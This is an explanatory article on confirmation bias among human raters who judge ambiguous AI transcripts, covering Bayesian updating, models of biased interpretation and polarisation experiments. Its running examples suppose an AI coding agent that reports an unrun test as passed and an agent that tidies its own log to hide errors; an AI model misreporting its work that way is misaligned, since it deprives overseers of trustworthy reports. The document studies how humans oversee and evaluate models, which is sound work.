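# Confirmation bias in human raters of ambiguous AI outputs

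## Raters, transcripts and the meaning of confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give evidence more weight, or a more favourable reading, because it agrees with what one already believes. Psychologists have looked for it in people who guess the rule behind a set of numbers, weigh arguments and sit on mock juries. It matters for AI because developers rely on people to judge their models' outputs, and those people often know, or think they know, something about the model before they start reading.

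Here, a rater is a person who scores or labels an AI model's outputs. Raters usually work from a transcript, the record of what the model wrote or did in one episode. Many transcripts fit more than one explanation of the model's behavior. For example, a coding agent that reports a success it never checked may be lying or sloppy, and raters often can't tell which from the transcript.

### Who rates, and for what

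Many human ratings are used to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it, people rank alternative outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness, and the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. A second model learns to predict the scores, and the developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that score well. The labels can be coarse. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which drew on 2,296 annotators in total, used a five-point scale to compare two responses, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other.

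Other raters apply safety labels. Coyne cites work at DeepMind in which annotators judged whether a reply broke a stated rule, such as a ban on giving financial advice. Still others check answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had freelancers check a language model's answers to questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

Auditing behaviour is the newest of these jobs and perhaps the hardest. An auditor reads a whole transcript for one named behaviour. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an automated version that continues a real coding session from partway through. The judge reads everything but is instructed to treat the original session as context and count only misbehaviour in the continuation. Without that rule, misbehaviour in the original session could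 bias the judge's verdict on the continuation, and a human auditor needs the rule for the same reason.

To call any of these ratings biased, one needs an idea of what the right rating would have been, and developers differ on that. Coyne separates three roles that a rater can play:

- Under "extension", raters stand in for the designers. The OpenAI team behind InstructGPT wrote that it was aligning the model to its own preferences, and it used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off when it selected labellers.
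- Under "evidence", raters inform the designers about something the designers don't already know, either a fact or what a community thinks. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF work here, since the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.
- Under "authority", a rating counts because of who the raters are, namely a representative sample of the public.

If the raters' verdicts determine the right answer, there is no independent answer to check them against, so it is hard to say what would count as bias. But whether an agent ran a test is a matter of fact, and confirmation bias is easiest to define and measure in ratings of such facts.

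### The score of an output and the belief about a model

A rater can make two judgments from one transcript, and people often confuse them. One is a score for the output, such as whether the answer contained an error or whether the agent did what it reported. The other is a belief about the model that produced it, such as whether the model deceives its users.

People base their beliefs about a model mainly on the scores given to many of its outputs, and those beliefs in turn influence the scores. Recchia and colleagues warn that even highly trained judges may assume that a model is extremely competent across many domains, and so lean towards judging it competent, or aligned with human intentions, on the task they are meant to test.

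Whether raters should use their prior beliefs about a model depends on what they are judging. If the log shows whether a test ran, the rater's opinion of the model should not affect the score on that point. If the rater is labeling intent, which no log shows, it is reasonable to draw on what they know of the model. If the question is about the model itself, the rater has to take earlier knowledge into account. How much weight that knowledge should get relative to the transcript can be calculated.

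### How far a transcript should move a rater

Suppose the agent that reports that a test passed when it never ran the test is either deceptive, which is the claim in question, or honest but careless. For illustration, assume a deceptive model would produce such a transcript with probability 0.3 and a careless one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the transcript if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5.

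The prior is the probability a rater assigns to the claim before reading the transcript, and the posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Bayes' rule relates them most simply in odds, p/(1−p), where the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum.

log odds after = log odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

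A rater who starts at 0.20 has odds of 0.25. Multiplied by 1.5, these become 0.375, which is a probability of about 0.27. A rater who starts at 0.80 has odds of 4, which become 6, or about 0.86. On the log-odds scale one rater goes from −1.39 to −0.98 and the other from 1.39 to 1.79. Both have moved by 0.41, the logarithm of 1.5. (In percentage points they moved by about 7 and 6, so anyone who compared raw probabilities would wrongly conclude that the doubter had reacted more strongly.)

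The two still disagree almost as much as before, though neither has made a mistake, so disagreement after shared evidence is not a sign of bias. Bringing such people together takes a lot of weak evidence. Ten transcripts like this one would raise the doubter's probability to 0.94 and the believer's above 0.99, provided the episodes are independent. Independence means that once the type of model is known, the outcome of one episode doesn't help predict the next.

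The ratio of 1.5 depends on the alternative hypothesis. Nickerson (1998), in a review also titled *Confirmation Bias*, points out that a hypothesis has a separate likelihood ratio against each of its rivals. If the rival were an honest and careful model, which might write such a transcript once in a hundred episodes, the ratio would be 30. Two raters who picture different rivals can therefore read the same lines, reason well, and disagree widely about how damning they are. A transcript is ambiguous, as the term is used here, when its likelihood ratio is close to 1 or when competent raters dispute the ratio.

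The arithmetic also shows what goes wrong when people confuse the two kinds of judgment. Suppose the rater who began at 0.80 files the transcript as "deceptive, 0.86". Most of that figure comes from the rater's prior, and the transcript added only 0.41 in log odds. A safety team that also starts at 0.80 then reads the file and treats the 0.86 as fresh evidence. It multiplies its prior odds of 4 to 1 by the rater's odds of 6 to 1 and arrives at 0.96. The team has counted the same prior twice, even though nobody misread the transcript.

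### What counts as confirmation bias

By this standard, a rater shows confirmation bias when the weight they give a transcript depends on whether it agrees with their prior. A rater can start with a strong prior or end up confident without being biased in this sense.

Nickerson adds that the term usually refers to "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence", so a prosecutor who deliberately builds a one-sided case isn't an example. People who badly want a claim to be true show the bias, but so do people with no stake in the answer. Paying raters a flat fee and giving them no reason to care about the result would therefore not rule it out.

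A rater can be biased without any motive, by asking only how well the transcript fits the favoured claim ("would a deceptive model write this?") and never how well it fits the rival. In the example, such a rater would consider only the 0.3 and not the 0.2. Psychologists call this pseudodiagnosticity, and Nickerson reports an argument by Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom that much of what researchers have interpreted as confirmation bias results from it.

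The next table follows four imaginary raters who all start at 0.80 and each read one of two transcripts. The transcript that favours deception is the untested test, with its ratio of 1.5. The transcript that favours carelessness has the inverse ratio. It might show an agent volunteering that it forgot to run the test, which a deceptive model would do with probability 0.2 and a careless one with probability 0.3.

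| How the rater weighs evidence (in log odds) | After the transcript that favours deception | After the transcript that favours carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| As Bayes' rule requires | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Agreeing evidence doubled, opposing evidence halved (confirmation bias) | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| All evidence halved (conservatism) | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| All evidence doubled (overreaction) | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Researchers who showed raters only the first transcript could not distinguish a biased rater from one who overreacts to everything, and with only the second they could not distinguish a biased rater from a conservative one. They need to see how raters respond to evidence both for and against their beliefs.

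Psychologists commonly divide the bias by the stage at which it enters: search, interpretation or recall.

Biased search concerns which evidence a person looks for. In a classic 1960 experiment, Peter Wason gave people the triplet 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it by proposing further triplets, each of which he marked as fitting or not. Someone who suspected "successive even numbers" would typically propose more successive even numbers. If the real rule was any increasing numbers, these would all fit too, so they could never expose the error. Similarly, a rater who suspects deception in a long agent session might look up every success the agent claimed and skip the passages where it admitted failure. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, are wary of calling Wason's result a bias in the same sense as the other biases. Most participants eventually found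 the rule, and testing cases that should fit is a search strategy that doesn't require any wish to be right. Hahn and Harris argue that search needs a different standard from the evaluation of evidence already in hand, and that standard isn't trivial to specify.

Biased interpretation is a slanted reading of evidence that everyone can see, and Bayes' rule directly supplies the standard for judging whether a reading is slanted. Nickerson describes work by Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether it bore on a theory they favoured. Biased interpretation is the central case for raters of ambiguous transcripts, and there are formal models of how a prior could produce such misreadings.

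Biased recall occurs later. Kuhn's participants tended to remember the evidence as more consistent with their theories than it had been, sometimes because they misremembered the evidence and sometimes the theory. This is much more likely to affect a rater who reads forty transcripts and then gives an overall opinion of the model than one who scores a single transcript with the text still open.

### Deference, anchoring and conservatism

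Deference means accepting an AI system's answer because the system gave it. Researchers call excessive deference automation bias. A rater with confirmation bias instead follows their own belief, which may just as well contradict the system's answer.

The BehavioralEconomics.com entry *Confirmation bias* describes anchoring as reliance on information that came early in the process. Anchoring therefore depends on the order in which information arrives, not on whether it agrees with an existing belief.

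Conservatism means changing one's opinion too little, whichever way the evidence points. The evidence for it comes largely from 1960s experiments with bags of coloured chips. For example, participants knew that one bag held 60% red chips and 40% blue, and that another held the reverse. They saw chips drawn from one of the bags and stated how likely it was to be the mostly red one. A single red chip has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, the same as that of the untested test. The main result, as Hahn and Harris summarise it, was that people moved in the right direction but less far than Bayes' rule required. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a reprint of a 1968 chapter, stresses that the shortfall was orderly, with opinion change usually proportional to the correct amount.

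It is less clear what this predicts for transcripts. One of the old studies, by DuCharme, found that people were close to optimal while they stayed within about 1 unit of log odds of where they started, and conservative only beyond that. A single ambiguous transcript, worth 0.41, is well inside this range, but a run of ten is not. Participants in the chip studies also knew the contents of the bags, whereas raters are not told the probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) write in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* that earlier research suggests people tend to underweight their priors as well as the evidence, to a degree that varies with the person and the situation. A rater who neglects the prior may therefore seem open-minded but still judge the transcript wrongly.

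### Random error

Random error, or noise, is scatter in judgments that has no consistent direction. It can arise when a rater skims a line, hits the wrong key, or feels stricter before lunch. Bias, in the statistical sense that Hahn and Harris recommend, is the gap between the average judgment and the truth. They insist that a deviation must be systematic over a range of cases to count as bias. One rater going from 0.80 to 0.90 on one transcript is not enough to establish it.

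The distinction decides what a lab should do about bad ratings. More raters will help with random error, because independent slips cancel in the average, but they leave untouched any bias that the raters share. If everyone on a panel has heard that a model is deceptive, and everyone leans the same way on ambiguous transcripts, a larger panel will only settle more firmly on the wrong number. (A panel with opposite expectations is a different matter, since its biases may partly cancel and the average can look fine while most of the individual ratings are off.)

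Real disagreement among raters is seldom purely random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews work in which annotators' beliefs and identities influenced how they labelled toxic language, and proposes that the same person may also judge differently as working conditions change. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency tended in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any raters would probably have flipped some of those verdicts, since close votes change easily. The consistent direction is harder to attribute to chance, but without an independent measure of harm, it doesn't show whether the majority was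 right before or after the removal.

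## How a prior belief changes the reading of an ambiguous transcript

Economists have built two models of how a rater's prior belief can distort the weight they give a transcript. In one, people misread evidence against their beliefs. In the other, they make a reasonable guess about unclear evidence and then forget that it was a guess.

### Misreading evidence that disagrees

The misreading model comes from *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999). An agent tries to work out which of two claims is true from a series of signals, each more likely to be right than wrong. Once the agent leans towards one claim, there is a fixed probability that it misreads any signal for the other claim as support for the first. It reads signals that agree with its leaning correctly. The agent doesn't know it is misreading signals, and it applies Bayes' rule correctly to what it thinks it saw.

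Suppose each transcript points to either deception or honesty and is right two times in three, so its likelihood ratio is 2 or 1/2. Suppose also that a rater misreads a quarter of the transcripts that go against their current view. The rater starts at 0.50, reads the first three transcripts as pointing to deception, and reports a probability of 8/9, or 0.89. But a rater who already suspects deception will see it in 3/4 of a deceptive model's transcripts and in half of an honest model's. The second and third readings therefore each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, not 2, and the probability after correcting for the misreading is 0.82.

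The problem is worse with long, mixed records. Suppose a rater reads seven transcripts, leans towards deception from the first one on, and counts four for deception and three for honesty. The rater calculates a 2/3 probability of deception. But the three honesty readings went against the rater's leaning, so they must be genuine and keep their full likelihood ratio of 2. Three of the four deception readings have a ratio of only 1.5 each, which makes the correct probability 0.46. This illustrates the paper's general result that the hypothesis an agent believes may be more likely to be wrong than right.

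More evidence doesn't always correct a false belief. Rabin and Schrag write in the 1997 version of the paper that if the bias is strong enough, the agent may become nearly certain of a false hypothesis even after an infinite amount of information. With the numbers used here, the bias is strong enough when a rater misreads more than a quarter of the transcripts that contradict their belief. Suppose a rater wrongly thinks a deceptive model is honest. Two thirds of the model's transcripts point to deception, but if the rater misreads more than a quarter of those, fewer than half of all the transcripts will seem incriminating, and the average transcript will push the rater further from the truth.

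The model is useful in practice because researchers can estimate the misreading rate from raters' answers, but it doesn't explain why people would misread in this way.

### Storing the guess and losing the doubt

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, supply a reason. Their agent can read clear signals perfectly well. Some signals, however, are open to interpretation, and the agent deals with each of these in three steps:

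1. It interprets the ambiguous signal as support for whichever claim it currently thinks more likely.
2. It stores the interpretation in memory and drops the fact that the signal was ambiguous.
3. It updates by Bayes' rule on what it stored, as if the signal had been clear.

Fryer and colleagues work through an example with twelve signals, which can be adapted to transcripts. An "a" transcript clearly points to deception, and a "b" transcript clearly points to honesty. These clear transcripts point to the truth 2/3 of the time. An "ab" transcript is ambiguous and equally common whether the model is deceptive or honest, so its likelihood ratio is 1. "None" is an episode with nothing relevant in it. Suppose the model is in fact deceptive, and two raters read the same twelve transcripts in the same order. One rater starts with a 3/4 prior probability that the model is deceptive, and the other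 starts with 1/4.

| Transcript | Suspicious rater stores | Belief in deception (from 3/4) | Trusting rater stores | Belief in deception (from 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a | a | 6/7 | a | 2/5 |
| 2: ab | a | 12/13 | b | 1/4 |
| 3: none | none | 12/13 | none | 1/4 |
| 4: ab | a | 24/25 | b | 1/7 |
| 5: b | b | 12/13 | b | 1/13 |
| 6: a | a | 24/25 | a | 1/7 |
| 7: ab | a | 48/49 | b | 1/13 |
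| 8: a | a | 96/97 | a | 1/7 |
| 9: none | none | 96/97 | none | 1/7 |
| 10: ab | a | 192/193 | b | 1/13 |
| 11: ab | a | 384/385 | b | 1/25 |
| 12: b | b | 192/193 | b | 1/49 |

The table is easy to check using odds. Each stored "a" doubles the odds of deception and each stored "b" halves them. The suspicious rater starts at 3 to 1 and stores eight a's and two b's, a net six doublings, which gives 192 to 1. The trusting rater starts at 1 to 3 and stores three a's and seven b's, a net four halvings, which gives 1 to 48.

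A Bayesian who remembers which transcripts were ambiguous would give them no weight. The remaining three a's and two b's would double the prior odds, moving a rater who began at 3/4 to 6/7 and one who began at 1/4 to 2/5. They would still disagree, but both would have moved a little towards the truth. The two raters in the table read every clear transcript correctly but ended at 99.5% and 2%.

### Useful for one transcript, harmful over many

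It is reasonable for a rater to use their prior to interpret an ambiguous transcript. In the model by Fryer and colleagues, every ambiguous signal was clear before it was blurred. For a rater with a 3/4 belief in deception, the probability that the original signal pointed to deception is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3, or 7/12. "Deception" is therefore the right label 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Fryer and colleagues prove that following the current belief is close to optimal for an agent who cares mainly about the decision at hand, and for any agent who starts out nearly certain.

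The label adds no information about the transcript, because the rater derived it entirely from the prior. When the rater later counts the label as evidence, they count the prior twice. This is the same mistake the safety team made, except that here one person makes it alone.

The paper's second version of the model uses a graded scale, which makes the double counting easiest to see. Suppose a rater expects an AI to score 8 out of 10 for evasiveness, reads a transcript that on its own suggests 4, and trusts the two equally. A fair estimate is then 6. The agent in the model treats this 6 as the transcript's score, averages it with the original 8, and arrives at 7. After ten transcripts, a Bayesian would give the initial expectation a weight of 1/11. The double counter gives it 6/11, and that weight never falls below one half. Each transcript also permanently outweighs the ones after it.

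Order matters in the simple version too. Fryer and colleagues rearrange their twelve signals so that the two b's come first, then the ambiguous ones, then the three a's. A rater who starts at 0.60 ends at 0.99 with the original order and 0.09 with the rearranged one, while a Bayesian would end at 0.75 with either. This resembles anchoring, although the model gives early information no special weight. Early transcripts shift the rater's belief, and the rater then interprets the rest according to that belief. Something similar may happen when people judge other people. *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, combines a learning model with an experiment on clients of financial advisers, and reports that first impressions and confirmation bias change what clients are willing to pay.

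If clear transcripts are right 2/3 of the time, an agent that always labels ambiguous ones to match its belief can become certain of the wrong claim once more than a quarter of transcripts are ambiguous. The threshold for misreading in Rabin and Schrag's model is the same, because labelling a blurred "b" as "a" amounts to misreading it. If half the transcripts are ambiguous, as in the example, the agent avoids the risk of this error only by labelling ambiguous transcripts against its belief at least a third of the time.

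One remedy in the paper is to label ambiguous signals by coin toss at first and follow one's belief only once it has become reliable. A lab is unlikely to ask raters to do this and doesn't need to, because a rater who can record "unclear" and keep that record has no guess to count as evidence. According to the paper's conclusion, people who must commit themselves on every unclear signal should polarise faster than people who seldom have to. A form that offers only "deceptive" and "honest" forces raters to commit themselves in this way, though the paper's experiment didn't test the prediction.

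### The experiment with research summaries

The method goes back to a 1979 study in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two invented studies to 48 undergraduates with strong views for or against the death penalty. One study found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and both became surer of their original position. As Jern, Chang and Kemp note in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), Lord, Ross and Lepper objected to the use of "evidence already processed in a biased manner" to strengthen the belief that had caused the bias, which is double counting. They did not object to students doubting a surprising study.

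Fryer and colleagues repeated the exercise online with 608 people not selected for strong views. Participants first stated their belief about whether human activity causes rising temperatures, or whether the death penalty deters murder, on a scale from −8 (certain it does not) to +8 (certain it does). They then read six short summaries of real research articles on the topic. In a pilot, other people had rated two of the six as strongly in favour, two as strongly against and two as in between. After each summary, participants moved to a new screen, without being able to go back, and rated which way the evidence pointed on the same kind of scale. At the end they stated their belief again, then went on to the other topic.

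People's prior beliefs influenced how they read the summaries. Readings of the same summary shifted by 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average) from one end of the prior scale to the other. In raw terms this is a modest effect. Each extra point of prior belief went with a shift of 0.05 to 0.13 points, depending on the topic and the type of summary, so two people at opposite ends of the scale would differ by about one or two points out of sixteen.

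Some details fit the model less well. The effect was not largest for the unclear summaries, as it should be if ambiguity allows prior beliefs to influence the reading. For climate change, the slope was 0.08 on the unclear summary and 0.13 on the favourable ones. Fryer and colleagues caution that a step from 5 to 7 may not mean the same as a step from 0 to 1, so the comparison is rough. When they add a full set of demographic controls in the online appendix, the sample falls to 491 and the slope for the unclear climate summary drops to 0.03, which they can no longer distinguish from zero.

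The paper acknowledges that a prior that affects the reading is also compatible with Bayes' rule, so the test of double counting is whether beliefs then moved the wrong way. The summaries on each topic averaged out to roughly neutral, so a simple Bayesian should have moved towards the middle, if at all. On each topic, 32.9% of participants instead moved further from the average belief, and 55.1% did so on at least one topic, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that over half of the subjects polarised. When Fryer and colleagues measured distance from the zero point of the scale, the shares were 22.9% for climate change, 31.3% for the death penalty and 45.6% for at least one of the two.

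These shares are weaker evidence than they look. Everyone in the experiment read the summaries, so we don't know how many people would have become more extreme just from answering the same question twice. And if becoming more extreme on one topic were independent of doing so on the other, 55.0% of people (1 − 0.671²) would do so at least once, which is almost exactly what the experiment found. The shares therefore show no sign of a particular group of people who polarise. Everybody may be mildly biased, or a good part of the movement may be random error.

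The spread of beliefs across the whole sample is a better guide, and it gives different results for the two topics. If the summaries had changed nothing, chance would produce an increase in spread as large as the one for climate change about 3 times in 100. For the death penalty the figure is 45 in 100, so there is no real evidence that opinions moved apart, even though this was the topic on which people disagreed. On climate change, 541 of the 608 participants started at zero or above.

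Fryer and colleagues also report a pattern that contradicts both models. When they split the sample by prior, people skewed their reading of evidence that agreed with them and read opposing evidence fairly accurately, the reverse of what Rabin and Schrag's agent does. Some of the groups in this split are very small, and Fryer and colleagues leave the finding to further research. Expectations can also push judgments away from what people expected. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2019) point to work in psychology, politics and marketing in which people contrast an experience with their expectations instead of assimilating it. A rater who expects brilliance may well be harsher on a small slip, and a study that tests only for assimilation would miss this.

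### When Bayesians should move apart

Jern and colleagues show that the same evidence can rationally push two people in opposite directions. Many psychologists had assumed it couldn't, so they took the 1979 result as proof of irrationality. Such a split can happen when something besides the claim itself affects how likely the evidence is, and the two people hold different views about it. If only the claim affects how likely the evidence is, two Bayesians who agree on the likelihoods must update in the same direction.

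The source of a transcript is a good example. Suppose a rater receives the log of a long coding session, and it shows no errors and no corners cut. The software that runs the agent may have recorded the log automatically, or the agent may have written it, in which case a deceptive agent would have tidied it up. The following probabilities are invented, but two raters could easily agree on them.

| Who wrote the log | Spotless if the model is deceptive | Spotless if the model is honest | Likelihood ratio for deception |
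|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The agent itself | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The first rater starts with a 0.20 probability of deception and is 90% sure that the software wrote the log. Averaged over both possibilities, the likelihood ratio is 0.36/0.60, or 0.6, and the rater's probability of deception falls to 0.13. The second rater starts at 0.80 and is 80% sure that the agent wrote the log. The ratio is then 0.78/0.60, or 1.3, and the probability rises to 0.84. The raters move further apart without either being biased, even though they read the same log and agree on every number in the table.

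This explains how two particular people can diverge. In experiments, however, whole groups diverge, which Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *Apparent Bias* is harder to explain. The explanation would also need a reason why the people who suspect the model tend to be the ones who distrust the log. If the two opinions were unrelated, as many pairs would converge as diverge, and the groups would stay where they were.

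They answer that earlier evidence of the same kind has already divided people. If the two raters once had the same level of suspicion about the model, 0.50, and differed only in their views of who writes the logs, one spotless log lowers suspicion to 0.38 for the rater who trusts the source and raises it to 0.57 for the one who doubts it. After two logs, the figures are 0.31 and 0.65. By the time an experimenter recruits them, the people who suspect the model are the ones who doubt the source, and one more spotless log will drive the two groups further apart.

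Benoît and Dubra apply this to a 1991 study in which Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence an article about a false alarm that officials had caught within three minutes. Each side grew more convinced of its view. Plous also asked whether the system's failure or the safeguards' success mattered more for safety, and people's answers corresponded to the direction in which their views moved. The data fit two explanations. In an earlier draft, *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (2016), Benoît and Dubra say Plous thinks that supporters decided safeguards were important in order to protect their view. Benoît and Dubra think that people who already believed in safeguards had become supporters for that reason.

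The Bayesian and bias explanations predict different results for unfamiliar evidence. If the interpretation of a new kind of evidence depends on a question unrelated to people's earlier opinions, some Bayesians will raise their estimates and others will lower them, but the opposing camps shouldn't move further apart, whereas biased readers would. The 2016 draft cites a 1993 study by Miller and colleagues in which opinions polarised over the death penalty but not over affirmative action, where the researchers suspected that participants were less familiar with the arguments. This only mildly favours Benoît and Dubra's Bayesian explanation, because the researchers guessed that familiarity was the reason after seeing the result.

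Jern and colleagues ran an experiment in which they chose the priors. They showed 417 people a chart of how often patients with certain symptoms had each of four diseases, which belonged to two classes. Participants judged which class a patient's disease was in, saw two contradictory test results, and judged again. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease in the likelier class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. The result pointing to the rare disease was probably false, so participants should have become more certain. In another condition they should have become less certain, and in a control condition the two tests cancelled out.

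People's responses followed the theory, but only loosely. Among those who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain when they should have, and 63% became less certain when they should have. In the control condition, where a Bayesian wouldn't have changed their beliefs, 22% became more certain and 39% less certain. Without the extra question, the most common response in the condition that called for more certainty was to become less certain. The 22% is not far from the third of participants who moved outwards in the study by Fryer and colleagues, though reading research summaries is a different task.

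### What a test has to fix in advance

If doubt about a source can reconcile polarisation with Bayesian updating, some other hidden belief could presumably do the same for any result. Fryer and colleagues concede this about their own data. They write that rich enough priors over things the experimenter never asked about can rationalise any result of any experiment, which makes Bayesian updating impossible to falsify. They prefer their own model as the more direct explanation but call that preference subjective.

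A test avoids this problem only if those hidden beliefs cannot explain its result. Randomly assigning the prior does much to ensure this. In Benoît and Dubra's argument, suspicion of the model and doubt about the source go together because both come from the same history. If an experimenter tells randomly chosen raters that 80% of the models in a pool are deceptive and tells the others 20%, doubters of the source will be about equally common in both groups. Doubt about the source then cannot explain why the groups read the same transcript differently.

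The experimenter also has to establish how strong the transcript is as evidence by stating where it came from, who selected it, and how often deceptive and honest models produce one like it. Raters have to know and believe this information, or they may reasonably use their own likelihood ratio. If they see several transcripts, they also need to know whether the episodes are independent.

Raters should give their answers as probabilities. Benoît and Dubra doubt that people use 0 on a scale from −5 to 5 to mean a belief of 0.50, though that is the natural reading. Someone who gave a 20% chance to the claim that disguised extraterrestrials roam the earth could reasonably mark a 3 or a 4. The question should also make clear whether raters are to report their belief about the model or only how strongly the transcript points to deception. Otherwise the experimenter may mistake sound answers for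 biased ones.

One kind of reasoning is wrong under any set of priors, even when the likelihoods are in dispute. Jern and colleagues call it inevitable belief reinforcement and give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whatever colour comes up. This violates Bayes' rule, because if one outcome would raise a belief, some other outcome must lower it. The rater whose suspicion rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a spotless log must therefore drop to 0.69 on a log with a visible error. An experimenter can test for this error by giving two comparable groups of raters one log each. If suspicion rises in both groups, no theory about who wrote the logs can justify both increases.

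## What people expect of AI models and how they revise it

Raters come to a transcript with a prior about the model and a theory of how AI models behave, and they use the theory to estimate likelihood ratios. Few raters have seen a model's error rates, so they get these beliefs from other sources. Ed Finn of Arizona State University, interviewed in ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, thinks people bring stories about killer robots and superintelligence that don't describe the real systems very well. People also rely on what someone has told them about a model, on its earlier outputs, and on what they know about other people.

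### Judging a model by what people find hard

Someone who can't add 7 and 5 is unlikely to manage calculus. With people, failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one of high ability. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason the same way about AI, even when it fails on different problems than people do.

One study used 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, and defined each question's difficulty as the share of adult test-takers who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered 82% correctly. It got about one question in five wrong at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a question barely helped predict ChatGPT's errors.

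Participants solved ten of the questions and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. A separate group did the same for a randomly chosen person. They earned 5 cents for each question they solved and up to 10 cents for each prediction, under a rule meant to reward honest probabilities.

The 911 people who judged ChatGPT expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. They overrated it on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones. Each extra percentage point of human difficulty lowered their expectation by 0.32 points, compared with 0.66 among those who judged a person. Much of this difference may come from people's confidence that machines are good at maths, rather than from their only half applying human standards to AI. Among the most optimistic tenth of those judging a person, the drop was 0.35 points, close to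 the figure for ChatGPT.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested how a single output changes people's expectations of ChatGPT. They asked participants for the chance that it had solved a particular hard question, showed them how it had done on a different question, and then asked again. Participants saw a randomly assigned success or failure on an easy or hard question. Successes raised expectations more when the question was hard, and failures lowered them more when it was easy. The estimated difference between hard and easy questions was about 13 percentage points for successes but only about 5 for failures.

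The 13 points have another possible explanation. Raux (2023) explains in the experiment's registration, *Human learning about AI performance*, that participants would update their expectations only for hard questions, partly because those for easy questions were already above 90% and had little room to rise. A success on a hard question therefore also resembled the question participants were predicting, and they may have reasoned from one hard question to another without thinking about general ability. For failures, this resemblance works against the effect, which may be why the gap is smaller.

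The researchers also replaced participants who failed the comprehension check, which may have biased the sample. People who had seen ChatGPT fail were more likely to be replaced. If they failed the check because they couldn't believe what they had seen, the final sample makes participants look more open to unwelcome evidence than they were.

People can keep a wrong theory of an AI's abilities despite a lot of feedback. In another experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both grade-school and high-school problems, while people were right 78% of the time on grade-school problems and 23% on high-school problems. The best policy was to use the AI only for the high-school problems. But someone who believes in a single scale of ability will see the AI beat people on hard problems and conclude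 that it also beats them on easy ones. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when the researchers had introduced it as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, compared with 15% when they had called it a black box. These groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier, larger sample, fewer people also chose the AI for everything under the black-box label, but the share who chose the best policy did not increase.

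After maths, Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers, so when it fails, it typically gives a sound answer to the wrong question. Asked which car seat brand to buy, it might explain where to install the seat, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would more easily make the first mistake. The researchers had parents rate real failures for usefulness and for how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way. The researchers then selected five pairs of answers that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable the misunderstanding was.

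A further 905 current or expectant parents each read three good exchanges followed by two failures. Their estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more if the failures were unreasonable, and their trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of articles, 39% chose the chatbot after unreasonable failures and 49% after reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had read unreasonable failures used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of those who had read reasonable ones, but these were only about 6 and 15 people.

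Dreyfuss and Raux argue that these inferences can mislead, because Dewey makes some bizarre mistakes yet is usually right. They don't call the inferences a bias, since a user who knows nothing about a system may reasonably start by assuming it performs as a person would. Their evidence also doesn't establish the correct likelihood ratio, which would require comparing good chatbots with bad ones. If bad chatbots make far more bizarre mistakes, parents were right to react to those mistakes. The same applies to the maths questions, where we can't infer from one model's flat error rate how a weaker model would have done.

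Raters who judge motives may make a similar mistake. When a skilled programmer botches a trivial step, we might suspect they did it on purpose, but a language model may just be bad at that step. The maths experiments didn't test how people judge intent, so it remains a guess that people also apply this reasoning to models.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much wider range of questions, from law to arithmetic, taken from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions for language models. They use "human generalization function" to mean how a person who has seen a model answer one question revises their estimate of whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw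 how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such judgments.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, would do little to raise someone's confidence in a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used these pairs more often as the survey went on.

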